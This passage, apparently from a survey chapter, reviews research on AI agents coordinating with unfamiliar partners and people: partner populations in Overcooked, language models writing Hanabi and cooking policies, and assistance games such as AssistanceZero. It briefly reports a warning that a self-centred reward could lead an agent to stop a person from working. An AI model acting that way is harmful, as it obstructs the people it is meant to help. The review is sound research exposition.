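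### Cross-environment co-play

Varying the setting does not remove all conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed this with a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did much worse with new partners. In a new setting with a new partner, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's proposed method.

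That method, cross-environment co-play, varies both the partners and the kitchens. The first stage trains agents in self-play across generated kitchens and keeps an early, a middle and a late checkpoint from each run as partners, so six runs in Overcooked supply 18 partners. The second stage freezes these partners and trains a new agent with them, again across generated kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety with standard networks and got poor results. Zhang and colleagues added a prediction task. A recurrent network summarises the game so far as a vector $z_t$, and the agent uses that vector both to choose its action and to predict the next state. The full objective is

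$$\mathbb E_{m\sim\mathcal M,\;\pi_p\sim\mathcal P}\big[J_m(\pi,\pi_p)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first term is the average score over kitchens and partners, and the second penalises the agent for poor predictions. The agent already knows its own action $a_t$, so it mostly has to predict what the partner will do. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

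The vector also came to encode the partner's skill. A simple classifier could use it to identify whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The agent's behaviour also changed with the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and another pot contains two. The agent usually uses the nearest pot if its partner is well trained, leaving the other for the partner to fill. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the fuller pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

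Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 73 people to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, which were trained with cross-environment co-play, self-play across kitchens, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Averaged over the two kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the cross-environment co-play agent than with any of the others. They also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

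The comparison was harder for the co-play agent in one respect, because it had never practised in the two test kitchens. Neither had the self-play agent trained across kitchens, while the other four agents had trained in the kitchen where they played with people. However, Zhang and colleagues generated kitchens the way Jha and colleagues did, so the co-play agent had practised in rooms with the same walls but different furniture. The study also left out E3T, which had the highest scores in the earlier study.

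### State blocking

Training across kitchens requires a program that can generate them and a lot of computing time. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, proposed a cheaper method. It changes the partners' rewards and leaves the kitchen alone. The program picks a state $\tilde s$ from earlier games and penalises the partner for coming near it:

$$\tilde R=R-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon},$$

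where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that has to avoid its usual route must find another way to do the job, and each blocked state can lead to a different way. A single network plays all these partners, because the program gives it the blocked state as an input. The agent itself trains for the normal reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with a blocked partner.

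Blocking the only place to pick up plates would make a partner useless. The program therefore estimates how much value $\Delta V(\tilde s)$ the partner loses when a state $\tilde s$ is blocked, and chooses which state to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s))$. It starts with $\beta=0$, which makes all states equally likely, and raises $\beta$ during training so that it blocks essential states less often.

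| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Self-play across kitchens | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 479 | 251 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |

These are average cross-play scores from Kang and colleagues. On average, state blocking took about two and a half hours of training per kitchen, fictitious co-play a little over three, and GAMMA six and a half. One run of self-play across kitchens took 44 hours but produced a single agent for all five. In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agent had the highest scores in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork.

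The researchers tuned their method separately for each kitchen, which probably gave it some advantage. The method also uses E3T's random actions and prediction of the partner's next move. Without the prediction, its score in Coordination Ring fell from 316 to 193, so not all of its success there comes from blocked states.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that varying the kitchen helps more than varying the partner. In four of the five kitchens, fictitious co-play did better than self-play across kitchens, although the difference in Cramped Room was small. Jha and colleagues trained both methods for 3 billion steps, while Kang and colleagues trained fictitious co-play for 30 million, so the ranking may depend on choices such as training length.

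### Whether a population covers real people

The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can show that a population includes partners who behave like the people an agent will meet. No complete list of human behaviours exists to check against, and the number of conventions can grow very quickly. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in $4!=24$ ways. The fully trained teams from ten self-play runs can cover at most ten of these. Fictitious co-play with ten runs averaged 236 points in cross-play, compared with 987 in self-play.

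Zhao and colleagues proved that if some partner in the population is close enough to a person, the agent's score with that partner sets a lower limit on its score with the person. This condition is demanding, as a simple version of the argument shows. If the partner and the person would choose different actions with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, their games stay identical for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon=0.01$ and 400 steps, this is about 2%, so the argument guarantees very little even for an excellent match. In practice most small differences do no harm, but then the evidence has to come from experiments rather than the theorem. Checking the condition also requires data on people.

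Another approach is to train with a more varied population, though variety alone is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions, with 0 meaning that they act identically. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43, MEP's 0.34, fictitious co-play's 0.31 and cross-environment co-play's 0.30. Cross-environment co-play did best with people despite having the least varied partners by this measure. It also had varied kitchens and the prediction task, so the comparison doesn't show that variety is useless. But CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, even though they were the most varied, and partners can differ in ways that have nothing to do with people.

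The most persuasive reply is that agents don't need to have met every kind of person if they learn to adapt. The human studies support this for Overcooked, where several methods did well with people who weren't involved in training. The participants in these studies were mostly online volunteers who played short games in a few kitchens, and everyone could see the whole room. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of training partners. None of these studies shows that the approach would teach an agent to understand a hint in Hanabi.

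### Choosing between the three approaches

Human data is the best choice when people rely on conventions they have taught each other, as in Hanabi, because a simulated population would include those conventions only by luck.

Symmetry methods suit agents that are designed independently but have to work together. They are also worth considering when players have to exchange hidden information and no recordings of human play exist. In that case, an agent trained with a population of self-play agents would learn many secret codes that a person would probably never use.

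Training with a population of partners makes the most sense when everyone can see what is happening and people differ mainly in their routes, speed and skill. It requires a good simulator and a known reward. If the agent will always work in the same place, state blocking looks like a good starting point that needs few resources. If the place will change, the agent needs to train in many settings, since agents trained in one kitchen failed completely in new ones. Cross-environment co-play is the best-supported option there, but no study has yet compared it directly with state blocking.

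Designers who have a few recordings of human games can train an agent with both those recordings and simulated partners. In Liang and colleagues' study, the agent trained this way had the highest average in both kitchens. If there are too few recordings for training, designers can still use them to build a human proxy for testing the finished agents.

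## Using language models as partners or to write them

Language models are trained on a large amount of human writing, so they may already have learned many of the habits that other agents have to pick up from recorded games or simulated partners. Researchers use them in two main ways. In one, the model plays the game as a *text agent*. At every turn, a program sends the model the rules, its role and the history so far, and the model replies with an action. In the other, the model writes a policy as computer code before the game starts, and the code then plays without the model. The code is faster and cheaper to run than the model, and people can read it to find out what the agent will do.

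A model may write this code in a single pass without running it, or it may work as a coding agent that runs the code, looks at the scores and revises it. Two studies from November 2026, which share two authors, reached very different conclusions. Hayler and colleagues found that text agents and single-pass code often fail in tiny games, while Chirra and colleagues found that coding agents beat every specialised training method they compared in OvercookedV2 and Yokai.

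### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues used nine games that each isolate one coordination problem. In five of them, including Cat and Dog, one player has to signal something to the other. In two, the players must make matching choices at the same time, and in the other two they must take turns crossing a tunnel or a bridge. Five models, now about a generation old, wrote their policies as code in a single pass: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also played all nine games as text agents. In the prompts, the researchers explained that each policy would play with independently written partners and asked for the highest score with them.

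The tunnel game shows a typical failure. Two players start at opposite ends and have to swap places, but the middle has room for only one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rule that the player heading right should wait, while GPT-5.2 wrote one that this player should go first. Each rule works when both players follow it. If the players follow different rules, either both wait or both try to enter and block each other, depending on who starts where. Hayler and colleagues compare this to a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

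The mismatch in Cat and Dog between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which called opposite signals natural, was part of a pattern. The five models' code averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 when paired with code from other models, less than the 5 points guaranteed by removing the wall. Many of the policies derived their signals from an ordering, but not the same one. Some listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite code. The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

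Several text agents turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was another copy of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. It acted as if the two copies shared a code, but it had no consistent code.

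Familiar orderings sometimes help programs written by language models coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player sees that choice before moving. In one version, two signaling conventions work equally well, and a player who avoids arbitrary conventions would settle for a safe 8 points. The models' programs mostly used A for card 1 and C for card 2, and they averaged 9.53 out of 10 when paired with programs from other models. In the original version, only the reverse convention, C for card 1 and A for card 2, earns the maximum score. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48.

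More capable models did not always do better, and longer reasoning helped some models but hurt others. In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 points with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because it more often relied on its partner sharing a convention it had made up. Claude Opus 5 improved with effort, removing the wall in none of the trials at the lowest setting and in 74% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol, newer and generally stronger than GPT-5.2, removed it only 11% of the time even with high effort. The small open model Qwen3-14B chose the safe option far more reliably than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

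### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short advice, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Independent developers could agree on such a text without agreeing on any particular strategy, much as designers could agree to use other-play. Under the hand-written version, the agent should reject a policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. It looks for such conventions by checking whether a different but equivalent signal would work as well, or whether two similar players could swap roles.

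This advice solved Cat and Dog for text agents. Pairings among four models had averaged between −1 and 7 points without it. All 16 scored exactly 5 in every game once the advice was added, though each pairing played only five games. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were much less reliable. The advice also raised the average score of single-pass code paired with code from other models from −0.51 to 4.46.

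The advice can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can learn what a signal means from the results of earlier rounds. Paired with itself, GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the advice and 50 with it, because with the advice it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. In the bridge game, the advice made Grok 4.1 Fast's deadlocks more common, with each copy waiting for the other to go first. For single-pass code, the advice clearly helped in only two games.

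The researchers also searched for better advice automatically. One model proposed changes to the text, and the search kept versions that raised cross-play scores in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. It produced a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. This sentence worked better than the hand-written advice for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, but the gains for other models were modest.

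### Coding agents that test and revise

Chirra and colleagues gave each model its maker's own coding software, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. The agent received the rules, a template and a way to run practice games, but could not access the internet or the game's source code. It had two hours to produce a policy. Each model did this six times per game, always in a fresh session with a differently worded prompt. The runs had no access to each other's work, and the varied wording made it harder for them to match just because their prompts were identical.

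The agent was instructed to write a policy that would do well with independently written partners and to avoid private conventions. The official test feedback came only from self-play, so the agent had to judge for itself which version would work best with an unfamiliar partner. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own test partners, some of which were slow or read signals differently, and revised its code when they failed. The code was final after the two hours, and the model took no part in the games.

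*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar cycle of writing, testing and revising. But every player runs the same program and sees the full state of the game, so the scores don't measure how well the program would work with an unfamiliar partner.

The table gives average scores in the six OvercookedV2 kitchens. Each pair is the self-play score followed by the cross-play score between separate runs. The middle column gives the best cross-play score of any method without a language model.

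| Kitchen | Plain self-play training | Best cross-play without a language model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
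| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The improvement is largest in the Test-Time kitchens, where agents that haven't trained together have to work out a code as they play. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, agents trained by plain self-play score 194 with their own copies and −30 in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1's policies score 218 in cross-play. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the coding agents' policies score lower than plain self-play agents do with their own copies, mostly because the policies press the recipe button instead of relying on a private code.

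One of the policies GPT-6 Astra wrote as code for the simple Test-Time kitchen adapts to its partner. The cook who sees the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. This cook records the response, reuses markers that led to the right ingredient, and tries a different marker if the partner does nothing for a long time. The other cook learns what the markers mean, and if a marker changes after cooking has begun, it treats the change as a correction.

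Yokai gave similar results. The agents' scores below are for cross-play, and the human score comes from people playing with each other.

| Version of Yokai | Best without a language model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, colours stay visible to a player who has looked | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | – |
| 9 cards, players must remember | 0.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| 16 cards, colours stay visible to a player who has looked | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | – |

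The human figure is illustrative and comes from 25 games, so the comparison with humans is rough. The comparison with trained agents is much clearer, because those agents barely scored in two of the three versions.

In Block Grid, one of the researchers' own kitchens, agents trained with plain self-play scored 90 with copies of themselves and 31 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 74 and 66. In Pipeline Cook, another of their kitchens, the self-play agents scored 80 and 36, and Astra's policies scored 81 and 77. One of the Astra policies subtracts the ingredients its partner is carrying from the list of what the soup still needs. When the two cooks block each other, it normally gives way if it is carrying only a raw ingredient and its partner has a finished dish.

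Weaker models did much worse. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's policies scored 67 in self-play but 4 in cross-play in the wide Test-Time kitchen. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that 13 language models acting as text agents understood the goal of a cooking task well but were weak at actively collaborating and continuing to adapt.

### Written conventions in Hanabi

People who play Hanabi often learn a published set of conventions before they meet. The usual definition of zero-shot coordination leaves out this preparation, so in one version of their experiment, Chirra and colleagues gave each coding agent the beginner level of the H-Group conventions, with worked examples.

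At this level, a hint usually means either "play this card" or "don't discard this card". If a hint touches several cards, the rules also specify which one it is mainly about. Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple has reached 2. Alice tells Bob that a single card is a 4, and he reads this as a hint to play it. He can conclude that the card is red, green or blue, because those are the only 4s that can be played.

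The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. For comparison, the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows these conventions, averages 21.05 with its own copy.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions supplied | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
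| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid using Claude Fable 5.1's code | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The written conventions brought both models close to the bot's own level, but none of the four reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison reached 6 points when playing with the bot. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's policies also learned the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play an unhinted card. They carried out 32% of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them.

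The conventions made little difference when Claude Fable 5.1 played with the bots trained on human games, and its average score fell by about a point. Those bots learned from people who used different parts of the H-Group system, so a player who keeps strictly to the beginner level may not suit them especially well.

A model also has to be capable enough to turn the written rules into working code. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them. Text agents have had trouble too. Dizdarević and colleagues gave H-Group conventions to DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, and asked it to choose each move. It averaged 9.91 with the two-player bots trained on human games, and at least half of those games scored zero.

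### Combining written code with a trained network

Even the best coding agents scored two or three points lower than trained networks when playing with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is because a Hanabi player has to keep revising its beliefs about hidden cards over a long game, which is hard to write down as rules. A recurrent neural network can learn to do this from billions of steps of practice, but it can't be given conventions in writing.

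The researchers' hybrid method uses the code to guide the network's training. The network practises in self-play, and at each decision the program also checks what the written policy would do. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{hybrid}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SP}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi^i_\theta(a^i_{t,\mathrm{code}}\mid\tau^i_t)\big].$$

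Here $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SP}}$ is the usual self-play loss, $a^i_{t,\mathrm{code}}$ is the written policy's choice for player $i$ at step $t$, and $\lambda=0.2$. The added penalty is $-0.2\ln 0.9\approx0.02$ if the network gives that choice a probability of 90%, and about 0.92 if the probability is 1%. The network can still depart from the code where that wins enough points to outweigh the penalty. When several conventions would score equally well, the penalty favours the one in the code. This works much like training that keeps a policy close to a clone of human play, but with a program based on written rules in place of the clone.

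The hybrids scored about 24 in both self-play and cross-play, close to the best trained networks. They also had the highest averages in the study with both kinds of test bot, and scored slightly higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with itself. They used no recorded human games, though their conventions came from people. Their advantage over plain code shrinks as more players join, and with five players, GPT-6 Astra's code did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than its hybrid did, averaging 20.91 against 20.03.

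### Why the two studies disagree

Newer models explain part of the difference. Chirra and colleagues also had three models write code in a single pass, as Hayler and colleagues did. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, GPT-5.6 Luna's single-pass code averaged 3 in cross-play and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 132. GPT-6 Astra's single-pass code beat the strongest reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten test settings, so a capable model can write a good partner without any testing.

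Testing and revising the code also helped. Across the three models and ten settings, revised code did better in cross-play than single-pass code in 25 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's average in the simple Test-Time kitchen rose from 69 to 155. The coding software alone did not produce this gain, since the first version an agent submitted using it, before any test results, beat single-pass code in only eight comparisons.

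Differences between the games probably matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely removed the wall in Cat and Dog, yet its single-pass code averaged 130 in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where cooks also lose points for sending a clear signal. Removing the wall loses 5 of the 10 points at stake, while pressing the recipe button loses 5 points and a correct dish earns 20. A cook can also see what the partner does and try again, but Cat and Dog ends after one signal and one guess.

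These explanations are hard to separate, because Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games, and because GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a text agent in one case and wrote code in the other. Both studies told the models to prepare for independent partners, so that instruction can't explain the difference between them. Instructions do matter within a study, however. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models scored higher with their own copies but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater capability helps a model write policies for its own copies or for independent partners, and the instruction influences which kind it writes.

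### Whether shared training explains the success

Separate sessions with the same model are less independent than separate human designers, because they start from the same parameters and may make the same arbitrary choices. Different companies' models have probably also been trained on much of the same public text. A high cross-play score could therefore reflect similar training more than an ability to work with unfamiliar partners.

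Some evidence suggests that agents coordinate better when they share a model. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models on a game in which one player has to guide another to a target word through ordinary language. Pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that, without communicating, copies of one model that were told they were identical often coordinated better than a game-theoretic baseline. They did best when they had to choose the same action and were much less reliable in teams.

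In every version of OvercookedV2 and Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested, pairs of policies from different model families outscored the best earlier cross-play result. GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 was generally the strongest pairing. These scores can't depend on a convention specific to one model, but they could depend on conventions that many models share.

A narrower worry is that the models had memorised solutions to these particular tests. The researchers asked four models about OvercookedV2. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six kitchens. GPT-6 Astra named none and could not describe the kitchens' coordination problems, yet its policies beat every earlier method. None of the four could draw any kitchen exactly. The models' success in the two new kitchens is further evidence against memorised solutions. These checks don't rule out that the models used more general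 knowledge, such as how cooking games work or what researchers have written about coordinating with strangers.

The models earned 83% to 89% of the available points on questions about Hanabi's beginner conventions, but only 42% to 75% on problems that required applying them. Their knowledge of the conventions may explain why Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost 15 points with the Will-Hanabi bot even when nobody supplied them.

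Chirra and colleagues reply that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers. This is a good defence if the aim is a useful partner, since people would welcome an agent that knows their conventions. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agents can coordinate with anybody, because models may share habits with each other that people don't have.

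Evidence is mixed on how much background language models share with people. In Hint-Guess, a player shows one of their own cards to point out a card in a partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, because a more obvious one would point to another card. Hayler and colleagues found that text agents nearly always chose the hints that people would, while single-pass code did poorly because it relied on habits such as sorting the cards. Aharon and colleagues found that models did worse than people on focal points that depend on culture and consistently failed on ones that require numerical common sense. They warn against assuming that models share people's cultural and perceptual background.

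Neither Hayler and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues tested pairings that included people. The closest substitutes were the bots trained on human games and the Will-Hanabi bot. The OvercookedV2 and Yokai policies played only with other generated policies. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

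## Helping a person whose goal the agent does not know

In an assistance game, only the person knows the goal, whereas both partners knew it in the games described so far. Assistants that handle requests in ordinary language are often in the agent's position, because they have to guess what the user meant.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of such games. Each one is a tuple

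$$\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A_H,\mathcal A_R\},P,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal A_H$ and $\mathcal A_R$ are the actions open to the person and the agent, and $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. At the start, chance draws a state and a goal $\theta$ from the distribution $P_0$. Only the person sees $\theta$. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward $R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$.

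The shared reward gives the agent a reason to learn the goal and the person a reason to reveal it. It also keeps the agent from adopting the person's desires as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to help make it rather than want coffee for itself.

The agent's belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each goal. When the person takes action $a_H$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

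$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H\mid s,\theta).$$

The last factor is a model of the person, which gives the probability of each action under each goal. Suppose onion and tomato soup are equally likely at first, and the person walks toward the tomatoes. If 70% of people who want tomato soup would do this, and 30% of people who want onion soup would, the belief in tomato soup rises from 50% to 70%. After a total of four independent clues of this kind, it would be about 97%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and this belief, so the agent doesn't need to store the whole history.

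### Acting, asking and waiting

Suppose that the right help earns 10 points, the wrong help costs 10 and a question costs 1. An agent with confidence $p$ in its best guess expects

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

from acting at once. At 70% confidence, that is 4 points. If the person always answers correctly, asking first is worth $10-1=9$ points. Acting at once is at least as good only when $20p-10\ge 9$, which means $p\ge 0.95$.

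People sometimes misunderstand a question. If the answer is right with probability $q$ and the agent follows it, asking is worth $20q-11$. When the agent is 70% confident in its guess about the goal, asking is still better than acting on that guess if more than 75% of answers are right.

An agent can also do useful work before it asks what the person wants. On the podcast TalkRL, the researcher Rohin Shah describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Its best plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie.

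Shah contrasts this with a system that has two modules, one to work out what people want and one to carry it out. The second module can't plan to ask Alice a question, because only the first can ask questions. It has to bake the pie she most likely wants or wait for a better estimate. In an assistance game, questions and kitchen work are actions in the same plan, and the agent can take into account what it will learn later. Shah adds that the two systems differ in what they do, not in how designers train them, and that designers could train either with human feedback.

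### People who teach

Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards has another weakness. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour by assuming that they act as well as they can for themselves. But someone who knows that a robot is watching may do better by teaching it what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$.

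Let $\theta=0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples earn 1.02 points and one of each earns 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50 points. The person's own output is then worth 0.02 points less, but the pair's total is about 4.1 points higher. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$ (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

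The robot has to expect such teaching to interpret it correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pair of policies assumes perfect coordination before the game starts, and leave open how two independent players would reach it. An assistance game therefore doesn't remove the problem of conventions, because a person's way of teaching can be a convention the agent doesn't share.

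### Why assistance games are hard to solve

A full solution has to specify what the person does for every goal and how the agent responds to each of the person's actions. Even if each player moves only once, there are $M_H^N M_A^{M_H}$ possible joint plans for $N$ goals, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ agent actions. With ten goals and five actions per player, that is about 30 billion plans.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the calculation exponentially smaller. Because the person has full information, a planner can find the person's best action for each goal separately, without comparing every combination.

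Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which the person sees a new preference each round and acts, and the agent responds after seeing only the action. They proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best joint plan's score in the long run. They also gave the first efficient algorithms proved to reach that level. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which limits its use with real people. The pair learns faster if they start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to the agent's policies.

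Designers can simplify the problem by assuming a fixed model of how the person behaves. The agent then faces a one-player task with a hidden goal, but the number of possible goals can still be enormous.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an agent to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the agent does not. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but this one has more than $10^{400}$. The pair gains 1 point for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and loses 1 for each mistake.

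An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and the shared score also depended on the person's moves. Rewarding the agent only for its own work, with an extra incentive to place correct blocks, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since an agent might learn to stop the person from working so that it could do the work itself.

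AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and go by searching through possible future moves. Such a search requires the reward and the other player's next move, both of which depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore has a recurrent network with four outputs:

- the probability of each action the agent might take
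- the expected future score
- the probability of each block type at every place in the blueprint
- the probability of each action the person might take next

During the search, the program tries an action for the agent, draws a human action from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

$$\hat R(h,a_H,a_R)=\sum_{\theta}\hat p(\theta\mid h')\,R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta).$$

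Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the new actions. If the network gives an 80% chance that a block belongs somewhere, placing it is worth $0.8-0.2=0.6$ points. At 40%, placing it is worth $-0.2$, so waiting is better unless the move has some later benefit. Training then adjusts the network toward the actions the search favoured. The finished network did as well without the search.

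The researchers also had to choose a model of the person. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. The two models trained only to maximise the score built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Behaviour cloning predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best models used piKL, which combines behaviour cloning with planning. One of these finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The researchers used it to train the final assistant.

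The table shows the results with this simulated person. The first baseline predicts what a person would build next, much as code-completion tools do. The second is the same program after further training to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
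| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

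This is good evidence that an agent can help with a goal it has to infer from a huge set of possible goals. The comparison with imitation is less conclusive, because the assistant trained by imitation learned from only about nine sessions with an expert helper.

### Questions from language-model assistants

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied assistance games to language models. Their method, REVOIR, has three steps:

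1. A language model lists things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The program simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would be.
3. The program asks the question only if this expected result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is better than the value of acting now.

The method also accounts for corrections. In the soup example, suppose the person can correct a wrong choice in time to still get the full 10 points, minus 2 for the correction. If the agent is 70% confident, acting at once is then worth $10-0.3\times2=9.4$ points on average, more than the 9 points for asking.

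In a test of household planning with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. General reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Another language model simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

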